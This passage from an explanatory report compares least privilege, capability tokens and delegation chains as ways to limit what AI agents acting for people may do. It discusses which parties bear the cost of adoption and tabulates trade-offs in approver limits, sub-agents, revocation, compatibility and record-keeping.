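How easy each approach is to adopt depends partly on who has to do the work. Surapani and colleagues point out that the operators of tool servers would pay for stricter checks, while much of the benefit would go to the companies whose agents use those servers. They compare this to the slow adoption of website certificates and email authentication. A company can narrow the permissions on its own agent's account without waiting for anyone else, so least privilege may be the easiest approach to adopt first.

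| | Least privilege | Capabilities | Delegation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver limit | Not enforced unless the agent's limit is no higher than that of its most junior approver | Enforced if the approver supplies the reference and the agent has no other access | Enforced if the approver is the subject and the service applies the subject's limit |
| Sub-agents | The company must restrict each one | They receive only what the calling agent can pass on, plus anything the deployer gave them | The approver's limit survives if the approver's identity reaches the service; under the OAuth standard, earlier agents' limits don't count |
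| Revocation | Simple for an account, but may interrupt other tasks that use it | Precise with a forwarder; tokens often rely on expiry | Cancelling the original OAuth token doesn't automatically cancel later ones |
| Fit with existing systems | Good; works with ordinary accounts and access lists | Limited; macaroons are in use, but no agent framework that Surapani and colleagues reviewed enforces capabilities from end to end | Moderate; token exchange is a published standard, but the proposals for longer chains are still drafts |
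| Record-keeping | Usually shows the agent's account, not the approver | Needs a separate log, or signed tokens such as AIP | Can show the person and each agent, but shows the approver only if the company includes them |
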